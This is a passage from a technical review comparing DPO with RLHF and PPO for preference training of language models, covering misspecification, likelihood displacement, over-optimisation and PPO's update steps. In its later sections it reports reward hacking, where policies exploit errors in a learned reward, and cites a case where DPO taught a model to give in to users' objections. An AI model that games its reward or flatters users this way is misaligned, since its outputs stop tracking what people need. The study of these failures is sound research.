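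where 𝓡 is the set of implicit rewards the policy can express, n_ab is the number of times the data compare answers a and b, and each KL term measures the error in the predicted preference rate for that pair. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto 𝓡. If 𝓡 contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, some preference rates have to be wrong, and DPO gets the most frequently compared pairs right at the expense of the others.

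Their example has three answers, here called D, E and F, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy again has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. θ starts at 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. Changing θ makes either D or E more probable and the other less probable. Relative to F, the implicit rewards of D, E and F are βθ, −βθ and 0, whereas the true ones are 1, 2 and 0, so no value of θ fits all three pairs.

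If most comparisons are between D and F, the best-fitting θ is positive, since people prefer D to F. But a positive θ also lowers E, the best answer. The table shows the exact optimum for each method at β = 1.

| | D (reward 2) | E (reward 3) | F (reward 1) | Average reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between D and F, 5% for each other pair | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.296 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
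| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

With the lopsided data, DPO halves the probability of the best answer and leaves the policy worse than before training. If the other two pairs are equally common, the policy moves in the wrong direction whenever comparisons between D and F make up more than about 65% of the data. The labels are accurate throughout, and only the choice of pairs changes.

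Better coverage wouldn't prevent this failure. The reference model produces each answer a third of the time and the data compare every pair, so the example easily meets the global condition of Song and colleagues. Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is also a stronger kind of counterexample than the one Song and colleagues give, which shows that a bad policy can satisfy an accuracy requirement without showing whether DPO would produce that policy. In this example, the bad policy is the one that minimises the loss, so DPO would produce it.

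RLHF can't lower the average reward in this example, because keeping the starting policy is always an option and has zero KL divergence. This depends on an accurate reward model. If the reward model could represent only the same rewards as the policy, fitting it to the same data would lead to the same compromise, and RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues also assume a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. There, the curved set of expressible rewards is nearly flat and easier to analyse. Their general analysis of RLHF and their proposed remedy need this assumption, but the example doesn't. The DPO loss in the example depends only on the product βθ, so lopsided data push θ in the wrong direction at every β.

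It is less clear how much of this applies to large models. The example is extremely restricted, with one adjustable number for three answers, whereas a network with billions of parameters can often fit every pair in a dataset of ordinary size. When it can, the projection is exact on those pairs, and any problem must come from answers outside them. The example seems most relevant to developers who train only a small part of a network, or whose datasets are large relative to the number of parameters they train.

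### AuxDPO

RLHF gets a better result from the same limited policy because it works even when the policy's implicit reward can't match the true one. At large β, it produces the same policy for many different rewards. In the three-answer example, only the difference between the rewards of D and E affects θ. Adding the same amount to both changes their rewards relative to F's, but the policy can't raise D and E together, so θ stays the same.

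Gopalan and colleagues build this freedom into DPO. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each stored answer and trains these numbers along with the policy. It restricts them to combinations that, to a first approximation, no change in the policy's parameters could help to achieve. The numbers can therefore account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express, so that this part no longer distorts what the policy can express.

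In the example, the restriction means adding the same amount c to D and E. Matching the true rewards relative to F requires βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2, so c = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. This fits every pair exactly, so the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears in the data. At β = 1, the average reward is 2.20, above its starting value but below RLHF's 2.42. The two results converge as β grows, but β is typically nearer 0.1 for language models.

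For large networks, AuxDPO enforces the restriction only approximately, through a penalty on each batch. The most informative test measured how often Llama-3.1-8B generated the correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Before preference training, the model was correct 25.4% of the time.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on other MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
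| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Most of the paper's other accuracy figures instead measure how often the model scores the preferred answer in a stored pair above the rejected one. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO improved this accuracy by 14% over the starting Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and training with AuxDPO improved it by 32%. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve such comparisons across three models, though IPO beat both in one of them. A model can rank stored pairs better without writing better answers, so these figures are weaker evidence than the exam results.

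The experiments show that AuxDPO helps, but they don't show that it does so by correcting misspecification. It may also help by reducing overfitting, because its extra numbers let the loss fall without any change to the policy. If misspecification were the main problem, AuxDPO's lead over DPO should shrink as more of the network becomes trainable. Gopalan and colleagues report a significant advantage when they train only the last block or a small adapter, but the results above come from training the full network, where DPO should be least restricted.

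### Which model is the weaker one?

RLHF uses a reward model and a policy model, and either may be too limited. Shi and colleagues analyse each combination of limited and sufficient models, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can express the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
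| **Policy model can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either may win |

Their example of a limited policy has the same structure as the one above, but D and E both have a reward of 1 and F has 0. Raising D's probability lowers E's by symmetry, so DPO leaves θ at zero for any β, and the policy still produces F, the bad answer, a third of the time. With RLHF at β = 0.1, the policy puts nearly all its probability on either D or E and produces F about once in 22,000 times. Gopalan and colleagues call this reward "degenerate and symmetric", and their own example shows that the failure doesn't depend on the symmetry.

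Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects fresh labels during training, can still end at the same inferior policy, even with the sampling scheme that brings its path close to RLHF's under better conditions.

The result reverses if the reward model is the one that is limited. Suppose the reward model must score F halfway between D and E, while the policy can be any distribution. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model unchanged. DPO finds the best policy because it doesn't use the limited reward model.

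When both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward and reach the same policy. Online DPO can then beat both, because its comparisons concentrate on answers the current policy writes, which makes the fit more accurate on those answers. In the remaining cases, Shi and colleagues construct some examples in which RLHF does better and others in which DPO does.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when the reward model was mostly frozen and the policy was fully trainable. It also won when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. The results fit the theory, but the experiments were small and the researchers could choose which model to weaken.

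Outside such experiments, it is hard to know which case applies. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's early win over PPO to a weak reward model, and RLHF's later wins to better reward models. They may be right, but nobody had measured beforehand how limited the models were, and the theory can explain a win for either method after the fact.

### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Small reward models often work well, even though this size gap seems to favour DPO. One explanation is that the reward model's task is easier than the policy's.

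A reward model scores a complete answer, but a language model writes one token at a time and must already favour openings that tend to lead to good endings. For an opening a followed by an ending b, the best policy behaves as if the opening had the reward

$$q(a) = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid a)\, \exp(r(a,b)/\beta)$$

Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and β = 0.1. If the reference model finishes correctly from one opening 10% of the time and from another 1%, the best policy multiplies the odds of those openings by about 2,200 and 220 respectively. A reward model only has to identify correct solutions, but DPO's policy has to learn how promising every partial solution is, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward.

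Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more data than reward learning, even when both models are flexible enough. In their two-token example, the reward depends on only k of d features, and n is the number of comparisons. The reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, but DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model needs about one-fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

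That result relies on a method that searches through small sets of features, which is generally too slow to use. The paper also analyses a practical version, whose error bound shrinks only as the square root of (k log d)/n. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only once n is around d² or more, where the practical method's guarantee is no better than that lower bound. The proof therefore shows that an advantage exists in principle, but not that ordinary reward-model training achieves it.

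Swamy and colleagues reach a similar explanation from the summarisation experiments in which online training beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, despite their equivalence proof. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with the DPO loss.

Several common explanations for online training's advantage over DPO were insufficient in these experiments. Poor regularisation can't fully explain it, because both kinds of run used the same penalty. Extra generated data didn't seem to help by making optimisation easier, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results. A more varied set of training answers wasn't necessary, because online training still improved on DPO when all the labelled answers came from the starting model.

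Their preferred explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, training finds a simple reward model from limited data, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best for simple rewards. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but correspond to no simple reward. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among generated summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

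The explanation also predicts that the gap should close when checking a summary is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, for which online training gained only about 1 percentage point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that compares a summary's wording with a human-written one, and online training gave no improvement. Predicting this score practically requires being able to write the human summary, so checking is no easier than writing.

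Both tests came out as predicted, but they don't rule out other causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so limited data also cover them better. And a reward model without access to the human summary will predict ROUGE-L poorly, which is enough to explain why it helps little.

### A different target or a poor estimate?

Considering what would happen with unlimited data helps to separate the two diagnoses. Swamy and colleagues predict that, if the difference between checking and writing explains the gap in summarisation, the gap would disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would determine the right policy directly. DPO would then have the correct target but need more data than necessary to estimate it. Missing comparisons are also a problem of estimation, but determining how often the policy should write C requires data that include C, however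 many labels there are on A and B.

With a limited policy, however, lopsided data lead DPO away from the best answer even with infinitely many accurate labels. DPO's loss ranks the available policies differently from the RLHF objective, so minimising it optimises a proxy for KL-regularised reward. Shi and colleagues likewise say that DPO "minimizes a proxy loss" in this case.

The same criticism applies to a limited reward model. Shi and colleagues show that, to get the best policy from it, one should minimise the squared error in reward differences between answers the resulting policy would write. Standard training instead fits preference rates on the pairs in the dataset. RLHF therefore also optimises a proxy in its first stage, and its second stage can't correct the errors.

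When developers train all the weights of a large policy and it can fit nearly all its stored preference pairs, poor estimation seems the more likely problem, and choosing better comparisons seems the more promising remedy. The case for calling DPO's target a proxy is strongest when developers train only a small adapter or a few layers, because more data of the same kind would not remove the error.

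## Does a larger margin mean better answers?

In experiments, DPO's margins have grown without wrong rankings being corrected. They have also grown while preferred answers became less probable and, past a certain point, while the writing got worse. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Later work has mainly tried to explain or remove these effects.

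### Wider margins, same rankings

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, which is how often a tuned model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This is a stricter test than checking whether the margin is positive, since a positive margin only means that the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more than its reference model does.

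They compared four public models with an ideal policy, one that perfectly optimises the objective DPO and RLHF share, given the reference model and the proportion of raters who preferred each answer. The ideal policy's results depend on β, so the table gives their median over a range of β values.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Ranking accuracy, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
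| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

The first column falls below 50% partly because people often prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but a model doesn't choose its answers by average probability per token. The ideal is also set high. If all raters agree on a pair, the best margin is infinite, so Chen and colleagues had to substitute a share of raters slightly below 100%. The ideal also describes a policy fitted to these same pairs, so some of the gap may only reflect differences in training data.

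Their own training runs avoid that last problem. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and tracked a sample of the training pairs. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the margin is at least βc, which means a loss of at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1:

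| c | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (reference model favours the preferred answer) | −1 | 1.31 or less |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 or less |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 or less |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 or less |

The DPO loss on the last pair can fall from 0.69 to 0.01 without changing which answer the model ranks higher. On the first pair, the ranking stays correct even if the loss rises to 1.3. The final rankings therefore come largely from the reference model.

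Chen and colleagues found that better rankings went with better answers only early in DPO training. They took checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during training and had a GPT-4 judge compare 500 of its answers with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept improving. The differences in win rate were only a few percentage points, but the same pattern appeared when they varied the reference model's weight in the loss, as Cho proposed. Forcing the model to correct more rankings could therefore make its answers worse.

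### Why preferred answers lose probability

The margin can grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers' average log-probability falls along with the loss. Policy B in the first section's example, which made both answers less probable, is one such case.

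Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the condition for it from a single training step. Let g_w be the direction in parameter space that raises the preferred answer's log-probability fastest, and g_l the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO step then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

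where C is positive and shrinks as the margin grows. The product g_w · g_l measures how far a change that helps one answer also helps the other. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the product is 5, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −4, in units of C. Both fall, and the margin grows. The preferred answer gains only if the product is below 4.

Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. It can also make both answers more probable when g_w is the longer gradient, which is a problem if the rejected answer is dangerous. In their runs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, DPO lowered the probability of both answers.

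The overlap is larger when the two answers share wording. In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs such as "Positive" and "Negative". The preferred answer gained probability when it was a single token. It lost probability when both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", and longer shared endings led to larger losses. When "Positive" is preferred, DPO raises the probability of these shared words after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the two contexts are so alike that the updates interfere. According to the researchers' analysis, the word that differs in the preferred answer still gains probability, while the shared words after it become less likely.

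### How "No" can turn into "Yes"

The preferred answer can also lose probability when the two answers share no wording. Razin and colleagues trained three models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and some of it went to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

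Their explanation starts with how a language model picks a token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and every token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points that way.

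This made-up example has one dimension, which stands for agreement. "Yes" has the value 2, "No" has −2, and "Never", a stronger refusal, has −3, so the direction from "Never" to "No" points towards agreement. The table shows what happens if the hidden embedding moves one unit in that direction.

| Token | Value | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 10% | 86% |
| No | −2 | 85% | 13% |
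| Never | −3 | 5% | 0.3% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to 46, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now outputs "Yes". In a real network, training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" up, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Yuan and colleagues prove that one-token preferred answers gain probability, but only for a model with frozen hidden embeddings, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

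For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the hidden embeddings along each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly.

To test the CHES score, researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each centred on a different percentile of the score. Preferred answers lost more probability in the higher-percentile sets and gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the losses. So although similar wording can cause displacement in constructed examples, it is not a good guide to displacement in ordinary data. Pairs with high CHES scores also often have a rejected answer longer than the preferred one.

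### Where the lost probability goes

If both stored answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Ren and Sutherland described a "squeezing effect", in which the gain tends to go to whatever was already most likely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this effect to lowering the probability of rejected answers that have already become improbable.

The effect follows from the softmax. When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of one option, it raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the most likely of them rises most. The table shows a step of the same size applied to an unlikely and a likely rejected option.

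| | Unlikely rejected option: before | After | Likely rejected option: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite among the others | 80% | 88.7% | 40% | 59.3% |
| Preferred | 15% | 8.7% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Another option | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.02% | 50% | 30.1% |

Lowering the probability of a likely rejected option frees plenty of it for other options, and the preferred option gets a little. If the rejected option is already unlikely, this frees almost nothing, so the most likely option's gain comes from the preferred option and all the others.

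DPO's upward push on the preferred answer would cancel this squeezing effect if the model stored a separate score for each whole answer. But a language model writes token by token, and once the two answers diverge, their tokens follow different contexts. The downward push then acts alone in the rejected answer's contexts, and shared parameters can carry its effects elsewhere. The squeezing gets stronger as training makes the rejected answers less likely.

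More recent studies found the same effect in other kinds of data. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs lowered the probability of every answer the researchers tracked, including variants of the preferred one, while the model's most likely output gained probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, finds squeezing precisely when the rejected answer is an easy negative, one to which the model already assigns low probability. The gradient weight on such pairs is small, but often not small enough to prevent squeezing. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated push against the rejected answer, not to preference optimisation as such.

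*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes a three-step sequence in DPO training. First, the rejected answer's probability drops sharply. Training then degrades into suppressing rejected answers without improving the preferred ones. Finally, probability spreads to answers outside the training data. In the paper's toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to responses that never appeared in a preference pair.

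The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing than its toy model. The paper shows that the loss has a steeper slope with respect to the rejected answer's probability than the preferred answer's, by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the preferred answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the slope is 100 times steeper. But gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly, and the slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size. An appendix to the paper also reports token-level gradients of similar scale.

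Yan and colleagues also contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients with respect to the two answers' scores balance. But DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards balance in exactly the same way. The important difference is that a reward model can lower both scores without raising another, whereas a policy that makes both answers less likely must make some other answer more likely.

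### When the shift does harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They think displacement may often be benign in general chat training, since DPO has improved many models despite it.

Some displacement should also be expected in a healthy run. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its samples. Their average log-probability then has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) plotted this fall against the quality of summaries. Quality first improved as the preferred answers became less probable, then declined.

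DPO training meant to make a model refuse more unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer. Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a test set of such requests, and the researchers labelled refusals as better than compliance, using a reward model to break ties. After DPO training on these pairs, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

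For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability again moved to the opposite response. Training only on pairs of compliant answers had the same effect. A developer would not have noticed the problem by watching the loss.

### Which remedies work?

The most common remedy adds a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This stops the fall in that probability, and in experiments by Yuan and colleagues, all four losses with such a term made preferred summaries steadily more probable. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probability of both answers to zero. DPOP, which penalises the policy when the preferred answer drops below its reference probability, stopped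 that answer's probability from falling but did not raise it. DPO with the fine-tuning term and BDPO, the paper's own method, both made the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

Keeping the preferred answer probable doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals by more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from varied models also avoided the problem. For safety data, clearly different answers therefore seem to matter more than a large number of pairs. It's unclear whether such strict filtering would suit general chat data, where displacement may do little damage.

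Other remedies push down the rejected answer less strongly. Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses separate β values for the preferred and rejected answers. On maths problems it consistently beat DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that uses a hinge loss. A suitable β for the rejected answer depends on the task. With β fixed at 0.1 for the preferred answer, poem writing was best with about 0.08 for the rejected one and got worse below that, whereas 0.01 worked well for maths. They suspect that too small a value turns DPO into plain imitation of the preferred answers. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge to reduce the push on rejected answers, and reports that this markedly weakens the squeezing effect.

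DPO can also use answers the model is likely to write, which gives the rejected answers more probability to lose. Yan and colleagues tested this on two maths datasets with Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. The figures are the percentages of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
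| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | A weaker 7B model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | A weaker 7B model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Baichuan2's own answers gave the best result for both models, but for the 33B model, pairs with no Baichuan2 answers came second, which the theory doesn't predict. The sources also differ in quality and style, so the table can't show that low initial probability made the other data worse. Pairing correct textbook solutions with the model's own errors, which is common for maths data, gave the 33B model no benefit.

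### Scoring unfamiliar answers

DPO's implicit reward can rank answers as a separate reward model does, so a developer can test how well it ranks pairs that weren't in its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that DPO gives up some generalisation in exchange for simpler training, and that RLHF is stronger on unfamiliar data. The titles of *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) indicate similar conclusions.

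Shirali and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in their experiment with invented user types. Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real preference data, using Baichuan2-33B. The reward model's accuracy on held-out Helpful and Harmless pairs improved steadily, while DPO's fluctuated. DPO's gains slowed sharply in the second pass over the data, which Yan and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

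The "No" and "Never" example shows one way an implicit reward can go wrong. At β = 1, the changed probabilities correspond to implicit rewards of about 2.2 for "Yes", −1.8 for "No" and −2.8 for "Never". The training pair is ranked correctly, with a margin of 1, but "Yes" gets the highest reward even though nobody compared it with another answer. A separate reward model can also score unseen answers wrongly, but scoring whole answers may make it easier to give similar scores to two phrasings of the same point.

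A model that scores preference pairs more accurately does not necessarily write better answers. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of each policy's implicit reward with the quality of its summaries. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among IPO models of the same size. Training loss was no better at predicting summary quality.

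### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues, whose study of over-optimisation in RLHF used a fixed reward model as the judge of quality, described the judge's score by a simple curve for policies trained with reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. When both are positive, quality rises from zero to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If optimisation continues, the policy can lose all of this gain, with quality returning to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

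DPO can over-optimise too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on TL;DR, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models wrote their best summaries after only a quarter of one pass through the data. With more training, their summaries got worse and the models drifted further from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest, and their summaries began to get worse almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at the largest size, which supports Azar and colleagues' case for a finite target margin.

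Gao and colleagues' curve fits these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the hump than for the particular formula. The two sets of curves also show different things. Gao and colleagues could plot the learned score against the judge's score, but DPO has no obvious equivalent of the learned score because its implicit reward changes along with the policy.

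Length explains only part of the decline. Human raters tend to favour longer summaries, and DPO exaggerates that tendency, especially in small models. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty, which changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

### Is reward hacking gone?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits errors in its reward. An early hunch was that DPO would move this problem from the explicit reward model to the implicit one instead of removing it, and the evidence since then favours that view. An RLHF policy finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. DPO never searches for such answers, but an error in its implicit reward is already an error in the policy, because both are the same network. Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a small recurrent network trained on a single preference,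 where DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Chance can also cause such errors, as well as gaps in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that arise when an answer appears in very few comparisons. In the first, a poor answer wins a comparison by luck and the policy learns to produce it. In the second, a good answer loses by luck, and training worsens a model that was already right.

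They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can suffer from both. In their examples, which have three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, with a probability of at least about 10%, the first kind lowers the policy's average reward by more than 0.15 compared with the best available policy, and the second kind by more than 0.1. The implicit scores in these examples are bounded, so infinite margins don't cause the loss, and staying close to the reference model doesn't prevent it. Adding the fine-tuning term that stops likelihood displacement doesn't rule out the second kind either.

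Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method, POWER-DL, that gives more weight to well-covered answers and gradually reduces the influence of labels that seem untrustworthy. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. They also checked whether chat training damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the worst of four set-ups, DPO lowered the starting model's score by 4.6 points, SimPO by 13.7 and POWER-DL by 0.6.

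A learned reward can also be misleading when the preference pairs are correctly labelled. Blank and colleagues studied one such case, in which DPO taught Olmo 3 to give in to users' objections.

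## In what sense is DPO more stable than PPO?

Developers call DPO stable mainly because it has fewer parts that can fail during training. PPO trains a policy on its own changing output using three other networks, whereas DPO fits one network to a fixed dataset. That makes a DPO run easier to complete. Whether a second run would produce nearly the same model is a separate question that researchers have studied much less.

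### One PPO update

Each PPO update begins with the policy generating answers to a batch of prompts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 512 and generated a million summaries per run. Because the answers come from the current policy, a bad update also worsens the data for the next one. A policy that drifts towards very short answers, for example, stops producing the longer ones that might have scored better.

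The reward model then scores each complete answer at its end-of-text token. An answer cut off by the length limit has no such token, so its score is meaningless, and Huang and colleagues replace it with −1. A harder problem is that some answers end properly but score too highly, because they are unlike the reward model's training data or because the reward model has learned a bias. In one test in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a reward model gave a long, invented biography of a gymnast a much higher score than a short, correct one.

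PPO then subtracts the KL penalty for each token. If β is too small, the policy can drift to answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and if it is too large, the policy barely learns. The right value depends on the scale of the scores. For example, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) settled on 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones.

PPO must now decide which tokens to make more probable. A value network, or critic, reads the text so far and predicts the total reward still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better things turned out than predicted. The usual estimate is

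$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where r_t is the reward at token t, V_t is the prediction just before that token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the prediction. This is right on average but noisy, because a lucky ending changes the credit of every earlier token. At λ = 0, it relies on the next prediction, which reduces the noise but carries over any error in the value network.

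Suppose a three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end. In one case, the value network predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 before the first, second and third tokens. In the other, it wrongly predicts 0.9 instead of 0.5 before the second token.

| Predictions | λ | Advantage of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
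| 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the wrong prediction makes PPO lower the probability of a token that belonged to a successful answer.

The last step changes the policy, within limits. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. At ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 10% earns nothing extra for rising above 12% if its advantage is positive, or for falling below 8% if its advantage is negative. This matters because PPO reuses each batch, four times in Huang and colleagues' runs, so the policy has already changed by the second pass. Clipping doesn't hold the probability inside those limits, since updates for other tokens change the same weights.

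The value network also trains on each batch to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that followed. The rewards it has to predict keep changing because the policy keeps changing.

### Memory and computing costs

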